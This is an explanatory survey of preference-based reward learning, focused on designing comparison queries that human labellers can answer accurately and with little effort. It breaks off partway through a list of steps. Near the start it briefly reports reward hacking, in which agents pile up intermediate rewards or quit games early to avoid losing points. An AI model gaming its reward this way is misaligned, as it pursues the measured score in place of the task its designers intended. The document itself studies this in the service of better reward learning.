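# Designing comparison questions that are easy for people to answer in preference-based reward learning

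## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what the labeller has to do

Preference-based reward learning teaches an AI system what to do by comparing examples of its behaviour. A person, the labeller, watches two short recordings of the system at work and picks the better one. A program uses hundreds or thousands of these answers to fit a function that scores preferred behaviour higher, and the system then trains on those scores. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game player, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers ordinarily write the reward as a formula, but here the program learns it from the labeller's answers.

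Learning a reward from comparisons is also called "reinforcement learning from human feedback". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats that as the wider term because it also covers ratings, corrections and advice in words.

### Why not write the reward down?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Later work often cites this paper, from OpenAI and DeepMind, as the start of the modern method. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to express "clean" in those terms. A designer can write an approximation, but the agent then optimises the approximation rather than the intended task. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases of this failure, known as reward hacking,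 in which agents piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal or left a game early to avoid losing points.

A person could demonstrate the task instead of comparing behaviours, but demonstration works poorly for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A person could also score the agent's actions one by one, but an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and few people can score consistently for long. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores.

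They also tested whether using comparisons instead of scores makes learning worse. Using a simulated labeller, a program that answers from a known reward, they fitted one reward function to comparisons and another to the true total rewards. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better. The experiment tested only the effect on learning, since a program can score as easily as it can compare.

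### Once round the loop

A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions, which the labeller usually sees as a video clip. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. A *query* is one question to the labeller, made up of the segments shown and the answers allowed. The loop in Christiano and colleagues' system runs as follows.

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and the program stores the trajectories.
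2. The program cuts segments of one to two seconds from them and selects pairs.
3. The labeller watches both clips of a pair and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie enters the data as half a vote for each clip. The program drops a "can't tell".
4. The program fits the *reward model* to all the answers so far. This is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a number; a segment's score is the sum over its steps.
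5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible. The agent's behaviour changes, and new trajectories flow back to the second step.

Acting, asking for comparisons and fitting the reward model all happen at the same time, so the agent never waits for the labeller. But the labeller has to keep making comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

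On most of eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons from a person did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which the researchers had no reward formula, using 900 queries that took less than an hour to label. The researchers answered those queries themselves, so the figures apply to labellers who knew exactly what behaviour they wanted.

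### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward model to choices requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards of two trajectories in the eyes of the labeller, the chance that the labeller chooses $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(R(A) - R(B))\right)}.$$

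The formula depends only on the difference $R(A) - R(B)$. This is the *preference strength*, or how much better one trajectory is than the other for this labeller. When it is zero, the labeller is equally likely to choose either trajectory, and as it grows, the labeller chooses the better one more reliably.

| Preference strength | Chance of choosing the better one | The same, if one answer in ten is random |
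|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 54% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The last column reflects a correction by Christiano and colleagues. Because people sometimes press the wrong key or look away, even when the answer is obvious, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the labeller responds at random. This assumption caps accuracy at 95%.

The unit of reward is defined only by the formula. A difference of 1 means that a labeller picks the better trajectory 73% of the time. Some versions multiply the difference by a coefficient for the labeller's reliability, so that a careful labeller and a careless one can have the same reward but make errors at different rates.

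The reward model is fitted by penalising it more for answers it considered less likely. If it puts $A$ ahead by 1 and the labeller chooses $A$, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the labeller chooses $B$, it is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31. The program adjusts the network to minimise the sum of these penalties over all answers. Up to a point, the labeller's errors are useful data. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a labeller who never erred would reveal only the order of the trajectories, while the frequency of errors also carries information about the distances between them. Learning those distances takes many answers, and a single answer at a preference strength of 0.2 carries almost no information.

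### Choosing the questions

A day of training produces far more pairs of segments than anyone could label. In *active learning*, the learning algorithm picks the examples that a person will label, so as to get a good model from few labels. Christiano and colleagues used a crude version of this. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show, and kept the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. They reasoned that labelling a pair on which all three agree would add little information.

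How much this helps is uncertain. In some of their own tasks, the selection did worse than picking pairs at random. Kaufmann and colleagues list the choice of selection rule as an open question. *LEMUR* (2026), which describes a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting priorities, reports that a selection rule based on the model's uncertainty stayed ahead of random choice in a simulated running task, but the margin was small compared with the effect of segment length.

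### Watching, judging, answering

For each query, the labeller has to watch the clips, judge them, and give an answer. Judging means working out what is happening in each clip, comparing it with what they want, and comparing the two clips.

Answering is the quick part of the labeller's job. In Christiano and colleagues' study, contractors could press the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". They took three to five seconds on an average query. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, so someone who watched both simultaneously, and only once, spent perhaps one to four seconds deciding and pressing a key.

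Labellers had to judge different things in different tasks. For one hopping robot, they were instructed to compare movement to the right first and use the height of the robot's centre as a tiebreaker. For a robot arm reaching towards a dot, they were instructed to prefer staying at a middling distance throughout to being near for a while and then far, so they had to average the distance over the clip by eye. Contractors labelling Atari games first played the game for five minutes, because short clips often make little sense to someone who has never played.

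In the experiments with real people, labelling took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. These are 2017 prices for non-expert labour, and labels for a task that only a surgeon or a pilot can judge would cost more.

Answering a comparison takes mental effort, or *cognitive load*, as well as time, and the two can vary independently. If one of two half-minute recordings of a car ends in a crash, the labeller spends half a minute watching but hardly has to think. Two one-second clips of a robot walking with nearly the same gait are much harder to compare, and the labeller may replay them three times and still be guessing. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues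 (2021) raise the concern that comparisons in general reduce the number of answers but may require more time or effort for each one than a simple verdict on a single action.

Researchers often measure load with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index of 1988. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) lists the index's six components: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. In the wording that *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023) reproduces, temporal demand is how much time pressure the person felt, and mental demand is the amount of mental and perceptual activity. Neither item measures how long the task took, so a study of query design also needs to time people's answers.

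Load also affects labellers later in a session. Kaufmann and colleagues note that fatigue and boredom change how much effort people put into a choice, and that some labellers stop choosing when the options overwhelm them.

### How long should a segment be?

Clip length is the most direct control a designer has over this work. Christiano and colleagues found that labellers shown very short clips needed a while just to understand the situation, while for longer clips the evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to length. A very short clip therefore takes less time to watch but is harder to judge, because the labeller has to work out from a few frames what the agent was doing. They chose the shortest length at which evaluation time was roughly proportional to clip length. That may still have been too short for the game Qbert, in which agents trained on human answers never got past the first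 level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

Whole trajectories can be hard to compare because each may contain a good stretch, a bad one and a recovery, which the labeller has to weigh against each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a drive divided into passing an intersection, reversing and parking, which a person can judge separately. The paper offers this as motivation and does not measure it, but earlier evidence is consistent with it. Using segments, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as two earlier studies that used whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human time. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also say that segments reduce the expert's effort. They add that a judgement on a whole trajectory does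 not tell the learner which states and actions were responsible for it.

How much longer segments help the reward model depends on whether one fixes the number of segments or the total number of frames. Christiano and colleagues found longer segments much more helpful per segment and much less helpful per frame. *LEMUR* compares segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps at 300 queries per teacher, and the longer ones do better, perhaps because they carry more context. But 300 pairs of 50-step segments contain 30,000 steps to view, compared with 600 for 300 pairs of single steps. A test with equal numbers of queries will tend to favour long segments for this reason alone.

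*SP3O* (2026), which trains an agent from segment preferences without a reward model, instead fixes the total number of steps the labeller can watch. With $N$ steps in total and $L$ steps per segment, the labeller can make $N/(2L)$ comparisons, so 6,000 steps allow 120 comparisons of 25-step segments or 30 of 100-step segments. The paper derives an error bound with two parts. The first arises because the labeller has to guess the value of each segment's final state, and the guess is inaccurate. This part shrinks as segments get longer because the guess carries less weight. The second is statistical noise, which grows with segment length because there are fewer comparisons. The best length is somewhere in between, but the bound does not specify it for a given task.

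Experiments with simulated labellers do not settle the question of segment length either. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) varied the length from 1 to 20 steps on synthetic preferences. Longer segments helped a good deal in one condition, slightly in two others and not at all in a fourth. The paper suggests that there may be a trade-off, because a longer segment shows more unusual combinations of events but makes it harder to tell which of them mattered. A simulated labeller needs no time or effort to watch a segment, so these results cover only half of the designer's problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting labellers adjust the length themselves as they go, or having the algorithm adapt it.

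### 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second?

Two clips of a good length are still hard to compare if they show practically the same thing, and active learning can make such pairs more likely. One common rule selects the pairs whose answers are hardest for the model to predict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those are the pairs with the most similar rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that these pairs are also the hardest for a person to compare.

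*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot reaching for a plate. The user has an ideal speed for the arm, which is initially equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. An algorithm that tries to rule out as many speeds as possible will look for a question that cuts this range in half, so the user may well have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

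In theory the question is perfect, because "4.9" would eliminate every ideal speed above 5 and "5.1" every speed below it. But in the kitchen the two movements look the same. Suppose the labeller's reward falls by one unit for each metre per second away from the ideal. The two options then differ in reward by at most 0.2, and at that difference (the first row of the table) the labeller picks the better one 55% of the time. An infallible answer would provide one bit of information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward, while an answer that is right 55% of the time provides less than a hundredth of a bit. The pair lacks *discriminability*, the ease with which a person can say which of two trajectories is closer to what they want, but the labeller still has to watch both clips.

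## How accuracy and effort change as trajectories become harder to compare

The robot arm's two movements, at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, are hard to compare because they look the same. A pair can also be hard to compare when the difference is obvious. Suppose the owner of a four-legged robot wants it to walk with its body level and 45 centimetres off the ground.

If one clip shows the robot walking at 45 centimetres and the other at 46, the owner cannot tell which is which. A larger picture or slower playback might help.

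Two clips may also look quite different but be equally good or bad. In one, the robot crouches at 29 centimetres, and in the other it walks on nearly straight legs at 61. Both heights are 16 centimetres from the one the owner wants. Watching again will not help, because the owner has already seen everything relevant. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) point out in *DAPPER*, a paper on training walking robots from comparisons, that people may be unable to choose between clips they can easily tell apart, because both are about equally close to what they want.

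In a third kind of pair, the clips differ in several ways, some favouring one clip and some the other. For example, the robot is at the right height but leans forward in one clip, and is level but too tall in the other. The owner has to work out how many centimetres of height are worth a degree of tilt, which they may never have considered. They may form a strong preference, but only with effort. Bıyık and colleagues suggested that queries may be easier to interpret if the clips differ mainly in one feature, though they tested this only on simulated users. The Info-Synth response model goes further and treats very unlike items as hard to compare in general.

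In the Bradley-Terry model, difficulty depends only on preference strength. This works for pairs of equally good clips, but less well for the other two kinds of pairs. If a gripper stops a millimetre short of a wine glass in one clip and knocks it in the other, the owner cares a great deal about the difference, so the model predicts a reliable answer. But the owner may not see the difference on a small screen. For the leaning robot and the tall one, the model may predict the answer correctly, but it has no term for the effort needed to decide.

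When preference strength really is close to zero, people must answer the same question many times before the preference can be detected. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates how many judgements are needed to show that people prefer one AI model to another. If a share $p$ of the judgements favours one model, a standard test needs about $2.63/(p-0.5)^2$ of them to detect the preference nine times out of ten. The same formula applies to two trajectories, as long as the answers are independent. Detecting the preference then takes about 50 answers at a preference strength of 1 and more than 1,000 at 0.2.

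Showing people more information does not always remove such near ties. Lee also looked at a site where people compare programs written by AI models and can see the programs run. In 41% of the comparisons between models, the preferred model won at most 60% of the judgements.

### Five people and a walking robot

Kadokawa and colleagues measured how people's answers change as the two trajectories in a pair become more similar. They trained a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk in 25 postures, which combined five body heights (29, 37, 45, 53 and 61 centimetres) with five tilts (level, or 4 or 8 degrees in either direction). The target was a level body at 45 centimetres.

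Five people compared pairs of candidate clips, shown below a reference video of the target posture, and judged which clip was closer to the reference. They could answer "Left is better", "Right is better" or "Can't decide". The researchers told them to ignore the gait and consider both height and tilt, but let them decide which mattered more. Everyone answered the same 105 queries in a random order, taking about seven seconds per query.

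To measure how close a pair was, the researchers first calculated how far each trajectory was from the target:

$$d(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left| f_k(\tau) - f_k^* \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of features (two in this test), $f_k(\tau)$ is the average value of feature $k$ over the trajectory, and $f_k^*$ is its target value. Each feature is rescaled to range from 0 to 1. The distance between two trajectories is the difference between their errors, $|d(\tau_i) - d(\tau_j)|$.

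The height range was 40 centimetres and the tilt range 20 degrees, so being 8 centimetres off in height counts the same as being 4 degrees off in tilt. Each adds 0.14 to the error. A robot that stands 16 centimetres too tall and tilts by 4 degrees is therefore at a distance of 0.42 from one in the target posture.

At low distances, the participants answered "Can't decide" on about 60% of queries. This share fell as the distance grew, and above 0.4 all five participants could decide every time. When they chose a side, they were right more than 80% of the time at every distance, and above 0.3 they were always right.

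The participants mostly declined to answer the close pairs and seldom got them wrong. Out of 100 queries at the lowest distances, about 60 produced no preference, at least 32 produced a correct one and at most 8 a wrong one. If the participants had been forced to choose and had guessed on those 60, they would have got about 62 of the 100 right, or slightly more. The same difficulty can therefore appear as missing answers or as errors, depending on whether the design lets people decline.

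The 0.4 threshold is a useful first estimate, but it comes from five people judging two features with the target on the screen throughout. Labellers normally have to remember the target, which probably makes close pairs harder to compare.

The distance measure also mixes the three kinds of difficulty. A crouching robot at 29 centimetres and a tall one at 61 have a distance of zero, as do two robots with identical postures. The measure gives height and tilt equal weight, although the participants could weight them as they liked. If one robot is level but 16 centimetres too tall, and another is the right height but tilts by 4 degrees, someone who cares mostly about tilt will choose the tall one. That choice is an error under the researchers' formula, so some of the errors in the test may be differences of opinion.

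Kadokawa and colleagues expect the threshold to rise when people have to judge more features at once. Their method needed more queries as the number of features rose from two to four to six, but a simulated labeller answered the queries, so they did not test whether people can weigh six features by eye.

### Why weak preferences take longer

Response time is another sign of difficulty, and the program can record it without extra effort from the person. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version of the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology.

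In this model, a person deciding between $A$ and $B$ gathers evidence over time. They first spend a fixed time taking in the question. A running total then starts at zero and drifts towards $A$ or $B$, with random fluctuations on the way. The speed of the drift, $u$, is how much more the person values $A$ than $B$. When the total reaches an upper barrier $a$, the person chooses $A$, and when it reaches the lower barrier $-a$, they choose $B$. The chance of choosing $A$ and the average decision time are

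$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2au)}, \qquad E[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au).$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a preference strength of $2au$. The second shows why people take longer to decide when their preference is weak. When the preference is strong, the total drifts quickly to a barrier. When $u$ is close to zero, the total hardly drifts and reaches a barrier only when enough random fluctuations happen to go in the same direction, so the average decision time is close to its maximum of $a^2$.

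| Preference strength | Chance of choosing the better one | Average decision time, relative to the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 20% |

Choices are more informative at the low-strength end of this table, and decision times are more informative at the high-strength end. Between strengths of 0.2 and 1, accuracy rises by 18 percentage points while decision time barely changes. Between 3 and 6, accuracy can rise by at most five points, but decision time nearly halves.

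The barrier $a$ represents caution. A more cautious person waits for more evidence before answering, which makes their answers slower but more consistent. A slow answer can therefore come from a weak preference or from a cautious person.

Li and colleagues combine choices and times using a relation that follows from the two formulas. If $c$ is 1 when the person chooses $A$ and $-1$ when they choose $B$, then

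$$\frac{u}{a} = \frac{E[c]}{E[t]}.$$

Suppose someone answers the same query ten times, choosing $A$ nine times and $B$ once, with an average decision time of two seconds. Counting $A$ as 1 and $B$ as −1, the average choice is 0.8, and dividing it by the average time gives an estimate of 0.4. On two other queries they choose $A$ all ten times, taking one second on average for one query and half a second for the other. The estimates are 1 and 2, even though the choices are the same. To combine many queries, the method assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and fits the weights to these estimates by linear regression.

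The researchers tested this on three existing datasets of people choosing between foods. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant, then simulated a learner that had a fixed number of seconds to find that participant's favourite option. The learner made fewer mistakes when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone. Response times helped mainly when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

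A third learner used only choices and concentrated on queries it predicted would be close. It did worse than the other two, because close queries take longer to answer, so it received fewer answers, and because it had to estimate in advance which queries were close. Although the result comes from simulation, it is direct evidence that hard questions can be a poor use of a labeller's time.

The simulated answers came from the same diffusion model that the method assumes, which favours the method. The model also treats the time each person spends taking in the question as constant. When comparing videos, unlike when choosing a snack, a labeller may take longer because a clip is long or because they replay it, which has little to do with preference strength. Li and colleagues add that paid online workers may not stay attentive, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response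 times.

### A slow answer or a slow labeller?

Some labellers are faster than others, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) never compares one person's response times with another's.

ResponseRank, their method, works as follows.

1. The program sorts the comparisons into groups within which times mean roughly the same thing, usually one group per labeller.
2. It ranks the comparisons in each group from the fastest answer to the slowest, and treats this as a ranking from the strongest preference to the weakest.
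3. It adds a dummy comparison with a reward difference of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. It fits the reward model so that the predicted reward differences follow these rankings as closely as possible.

If one labeller answers three queries in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds and another takes 4, 6 and 9 seconds over the same queries, their times produce the same ranking. An answer that took five minutes because the labeller was interrupted ranks last in its group, but the extra minutes have no further effect. The dummy comparison makes the model learn which clip the labeller preferred as well as by how much, because it requires every chosen clip to score higher than the rejected one.

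The fitting step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. If $s_i$ is the predicted reward difference in comparison $i$, the probability that comparison $i$ comes next in the ranking is $\exp(s_i)$ divided by the sum of $\exp(s_j)$ over all comparisons $j$ still to be ranked. With only one comparison in a group, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

With simulated response times, the method matched the ordinary model with 61% to 83% of the data. A competing method that converted response times directly into preference strength, without allowing for differences in speed between groups, did worse than ignoring the times.

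Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 online workers compared answers written by language models. The researchers suggest that the workers' other tasks (rating the strength of each preference, judging several categories and justifying their choices) may have obscured the signal in the response times. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a much better signal, and raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. The workers' own ratings of a preference as "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

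They also tried the method on simulated robots and driving, but took the strength of each preference from the true reward instead of from response times. Neither paper timed people comparing trajectories, so we don't yet know whether response times are useful for this purpose. A designer who wants to find out should at least time the choice separately, before asking the labeller anything else.

### Measuring effort

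Response time does not show how hard someone was thinking. The NASA Task Load Index measures this more directly by asking people to rate each of the six components listed in the previous section from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, they then pick which component in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their load, and these choices determine the weights for an overall average. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings without weighting them.

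People usually fill in the questionnaire after a whole task, so it suits a comparison of two query designs. Each participant might answer one block of 20 queries for each design, with the blocks in random order, and fill in the questionnaire after each block. The responses cannot show which of the 20 queries were hard, and they depend on what people remember. The "performance" component is the participant's own opinion, so someone who misunderstood the task may report that it went very well.

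Asking after each query gives finer detail. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rate the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. They also asked a yes-or-no question: "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?" Fifteen people did this for simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 for a real robot arm, with 30 queries per task. The two questions are useful together because a "no" means the clips looked the same, while a "yes" with a low ease rating suggests that they were equally good or involved a trade-off.

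Extra questions also lengthen the session and may disturb the response times, as perhaps happened in MultiPref. An answer can feel easy because the labeller noticed one obvious feature and overlooked the rest.

A labeller may also find a query easy without understanding its purpose. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a study of queries with and without explanations, in which participants separately rated how easy the queries were to answer, how well they understood the queries' purpose, and how well they could express what the robot needed to learn.

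The share of "can't tell" answers takes no extra work to collect if the interface already offers that option. In Kadokawa and colleagues' test, this share closely tracked the distance between the trajectories, and Lee likewise found that ties were concentrated where preferences between models were weak. But people differ in how readily they choose "can't tell". A high share may mean that the pairs are close, that the labeller is cautious, or that they are tired and using the option to finish quickly. The share also can't be used to distinguish clips that look the same from clips that are equally good.

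To count errors, researchers need to know the right answer, so they have to tell participants what to prefer. Kadokawa and colleagues did this with a reference video. *Asking Smarter Questions* showed participants three trajectories chosen under the true reward before the queries began. Error counts reveal labellers who are confidently wrong, which ease ratings cannot do. They don't measure the effort behind a correct answer, since someone who replays both clips four times may make no errors. They are also a poor measure of how hard people find it to work out their own preferences, because giving participants an objective removes part of that difficulty.

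In real use there is usually no stated objective, but a designer can still repeat some queries later in the session and count how often the labeller changes their answer. This will not catch mistakes that the labeller repeats.

### Simulated labellers

Most tests of query designs use simulated labellers instead of people. Researchers may need to repeat training ten times for each method they compare, with thousands of queries per run, and they cannot readily recruit people to answer that many. A simulated labeller answers instantly, and researchers can score the trained agent with the same reward that produced the answers.

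Early simulated labellers usually answered perfectly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistic and built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with several kinds of imperfect labeller.

| Behaviour | How the program imitates it |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency | It draws its answers at random from the Bradley-Terry model |
| Short-sightedness | It gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so the end of the clip counts most |
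| Random slips | It reverses one answer in ten |
| Skips | It declines to answer if neither segment's total reward reaches a threshold |
| Ties | It answers "equal" if the total rewards differ by less than a threshold |

The short-sighted labeller gives a step 10 steps before the end about a third of the weight of the last step, and a step 20 before the end about an eighth. The random slips are harsher than the random answers Christiano and colleagues allowed for, because half of those answers would still be right.

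Lee and colleagues introduced these behaviours one at a time. Two learning algorithms performed fairly well with ties and skips but often badly when some answers were wrong. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for 12 scripted users with different tastes, first using perfect answers and then using answers with B-Pref's errors. With their own method, the errors clearly lowered the users' satisfaction on only one of four tasks. On the other three, the change was smaller than the variation between runs.

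The errors built into simulated labellers resemble some of the mistakes people make, but they leave out much of what makes a query hard. A simulated labeller adds up the rewards in each clip and compares the totals, so two clips that look the same are no harder for it than two different clips that are equally good, and six conflicting features are no harder than one. Its random errors are as frequent on obvious pairs as on close ones, whereas the people in Kadokawa and colleagues' test made no errors once the distance exceeded 0.3.

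A simulated labeller also spends no time or effort on its answers. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing queries for a four-legged robot, with a budget of 2,000 queries and a simulated labeller that could answer "equal". Choosing the queries about which the reward model was most uncertain produced more ties than the other rules, but still gave the best-performing robots. The comparison is fair if the budget counts queries. But a person would have had to watch both clips of every tied pair, and according to the drift-diffusion model, these pairs would have been among the slowest to decide. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same rule would still give the best robots if the budget were set in labeller hours.

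A simulated labeller does not get tired, so it makes errors at the same rate on the first query and the two-thousandth. A programmer could make the error rate rise during the session, but without observing people, they would have to guess how fast.

One improvement is to test people first and base the simulated labeller on the results, as Kadokawa and colleagues did with their five participants. Their program answers "can't decide" when the distance between two trajectories is below a threshold, which they set to 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 in different experiments. Above the threshold it is always right, so at a threshold of 0.2 it makes no mistakes on some pairs that people occasionally got wrong.

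The DAPPER study also used GPT-5, OpenAI's image-and-text model, as the labeller. On queries from ordinary preference-based training, GPT-5 gave no preference 47% of the time, and 62% of its preferences were correct. On queries from DAPPER's own training method, which aims for pairs that are easier to tell apart, it gave no preference 24% of the time, and 85% of its preferences were correct. Because such models rarely choose "can't decide" on their own, the researchers had to instruct it to apply a statistical test first. It also saw only three still frames from each three-second clip, so the pairs it got wrong may not be the ones a person watching the robot walk would find hard.

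## Choosing pairs that are both informative and easy to answer

To avoid pairs such as 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, a selection rule has to favour pairs for which the labeller's answer is hard to predict but reliable. Bıyık and colleagues showed in 2019 that choosing pairs by information gain does this. Researchers had already used information gain in other kinds of active learning, but for robot reward learning they mostly used an older rule, volume removal, which has a flaw.

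### Why volume removal favours identical trajectories

The program keeps a set of candidate rewards and a probability for each one. One candidate might give a lot of weight to speed, and another might give most of its weight to staying away from obstacles. When the labeller chooses $A$, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that someone with that reward would choose $A$. The probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the "volume" that the answer removed. The program then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 again.

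Volume removal selects the pair with the largest expected loss. Let $\bar{p}$ be the predicted chance of the answer $A$, averaged over all the candidates. The answer $A$ removes a volume of $1-\bar{p}$ and the answer $B$ removes $\bar{p}$, so the expected loss is

$$\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p}) + (1-\bar{p})\,\bar{p} = 2\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p}).$$

This is largest when $\bar{p}$ is one half, which means that the program considers both answers equally likely.

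Now suppose that $A$ and $B$ are the same recording. Every candidate reward rates them equally and predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so the query gets the highest possible score. But the answer halves every candidate's probability and the rescaling doubles it again, so the program's beliefs don't change.

Bıyık and colleagues prove this for any number of options. With $K$ options, the expected loss is 1 minus the sum of the squared average probabilities, which cannot exceed $1 - 1/K$. A query made of $K$ copies of one trajectory reaches that limit. (One line of their printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them, whereas the rule itself averages first. Identical trajectories reach the limit either way.)

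Volume removal still worked well in earlier studies because, as Bıyık and colleagues explain, the search for the best pair usually stops at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the identical pair. But volume removal often produced pairs that were almost equally good. Adding an "about equal" answer stops identical pairs from being optimal, but learning was still slower than with information gain.

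Christiano and colleagues' rule avoids this particular flaw, because all their reward models predict 50% for two identical clips and so do not disagree.

### Subtracting the labeller's uncertainty

The usual way to measure information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward, is with entropy, written $H$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For an answer with two options, one of which has probability $p$, the entropy is

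$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If $w$ is the reward and $q$ is the labeller's answer, the information gain is

$$I = H(w) - E_q\left[H(w \mid q)\right] = E\left[\log_2 \frac{P(w \mid q)}{P(w)}\right].$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction on the right equals $P(q \mid w)/P(q)$. Substituting this turns a statement about rewards into one about answers:

$$I = H(q) - E_w\left[H(q \mid w)\right].$$

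Here $H(q)$ is the algorithm's uncertainty about what the labeller will answer. Volume removal selects pairs for which this is high. The other term is the labeller's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the labeller's reward exactly. It is high when the labeller would more or less have to guess.

Subtracting the labeller's expected uncertainty about the answer from the program's uncertainty favours pairs that the program cannot predict but the labeller can answer confidently. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) stress that they did not add ease as a separate goal. An answer that the labeller cannot give accurately provides little information about the reward, so a rule that maximises information already avoids hard questions.

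For identical trajectories, both terms are one bit and the information gain is zero. Information gain can never be negative, so this query, which is the best under volume removal, is the worst under information gain. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) proves the same for rewards more flexible than weighted sums of features.

### Two hypotheses about one labeller

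Suppose the program has only two hypotheses about the labeller's reward and assigns them equal probability. The table shows how the two rules score four pairs.

| Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Algorithm's uncertainty (bits) | Labeller's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ equal | $A$ and $B$ equal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $A$ better by 1 | $B$ better by 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
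| $A$ better by 3 | $B$ better by 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| $A$ better by 3 | $A$ better by 3 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.09 |

In the first three rows, the program assigns each answer a probability of 50%, so volume removal scores the pairs equally. But the answers differ greatly in how informative they are. At a preference strength of 1, an answer of $A$ raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 50% to 73%. At a strength of 3, it raises it to 95%. If the trajectories have equal reward under both hypotheses, the probability stays at 50%.

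The pair in the last row is as easy to answer as the one above it, but the answer is uninformative. Both hypotheses predict that the labeller will choose $A$ 95% of the time, so neither answer helps distinguish between them. A designer who selected pairs for ease alone could fill a session with uninformative questions, such as whether crashing is worse than not crashing.

Two hypotheses can also favour the same trajectory by different margins. If one puts $A$ ahead by 1 and the other by 5, the query provides 0.13 bits of information on average. The labeller would choose $B$ 27% of the time under the first hypothesis and less than 1% under the second, so an answer of $B$ would be strong evidence for the first.

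For the robot arm, under the assumptions used earlier, the same calculation gives 0.74 bits for a choice between 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second, and less than a hundredth of a bit for a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. Volume removal gives both pairs the same score.

### From the formula to a query

A program cannot average over every possible reward, so Bıyık and colleagues use a sample. For each query, their program does the following.

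1. It draws 100 candidate rewards from its current belief.
2. For each pair of trajectories, it calculates how likely the labeller would be to choose $A$ under each candidate reward.
3. It averages these probabilities and takes the entropy of the average, which is the algorithm's uncertainty.
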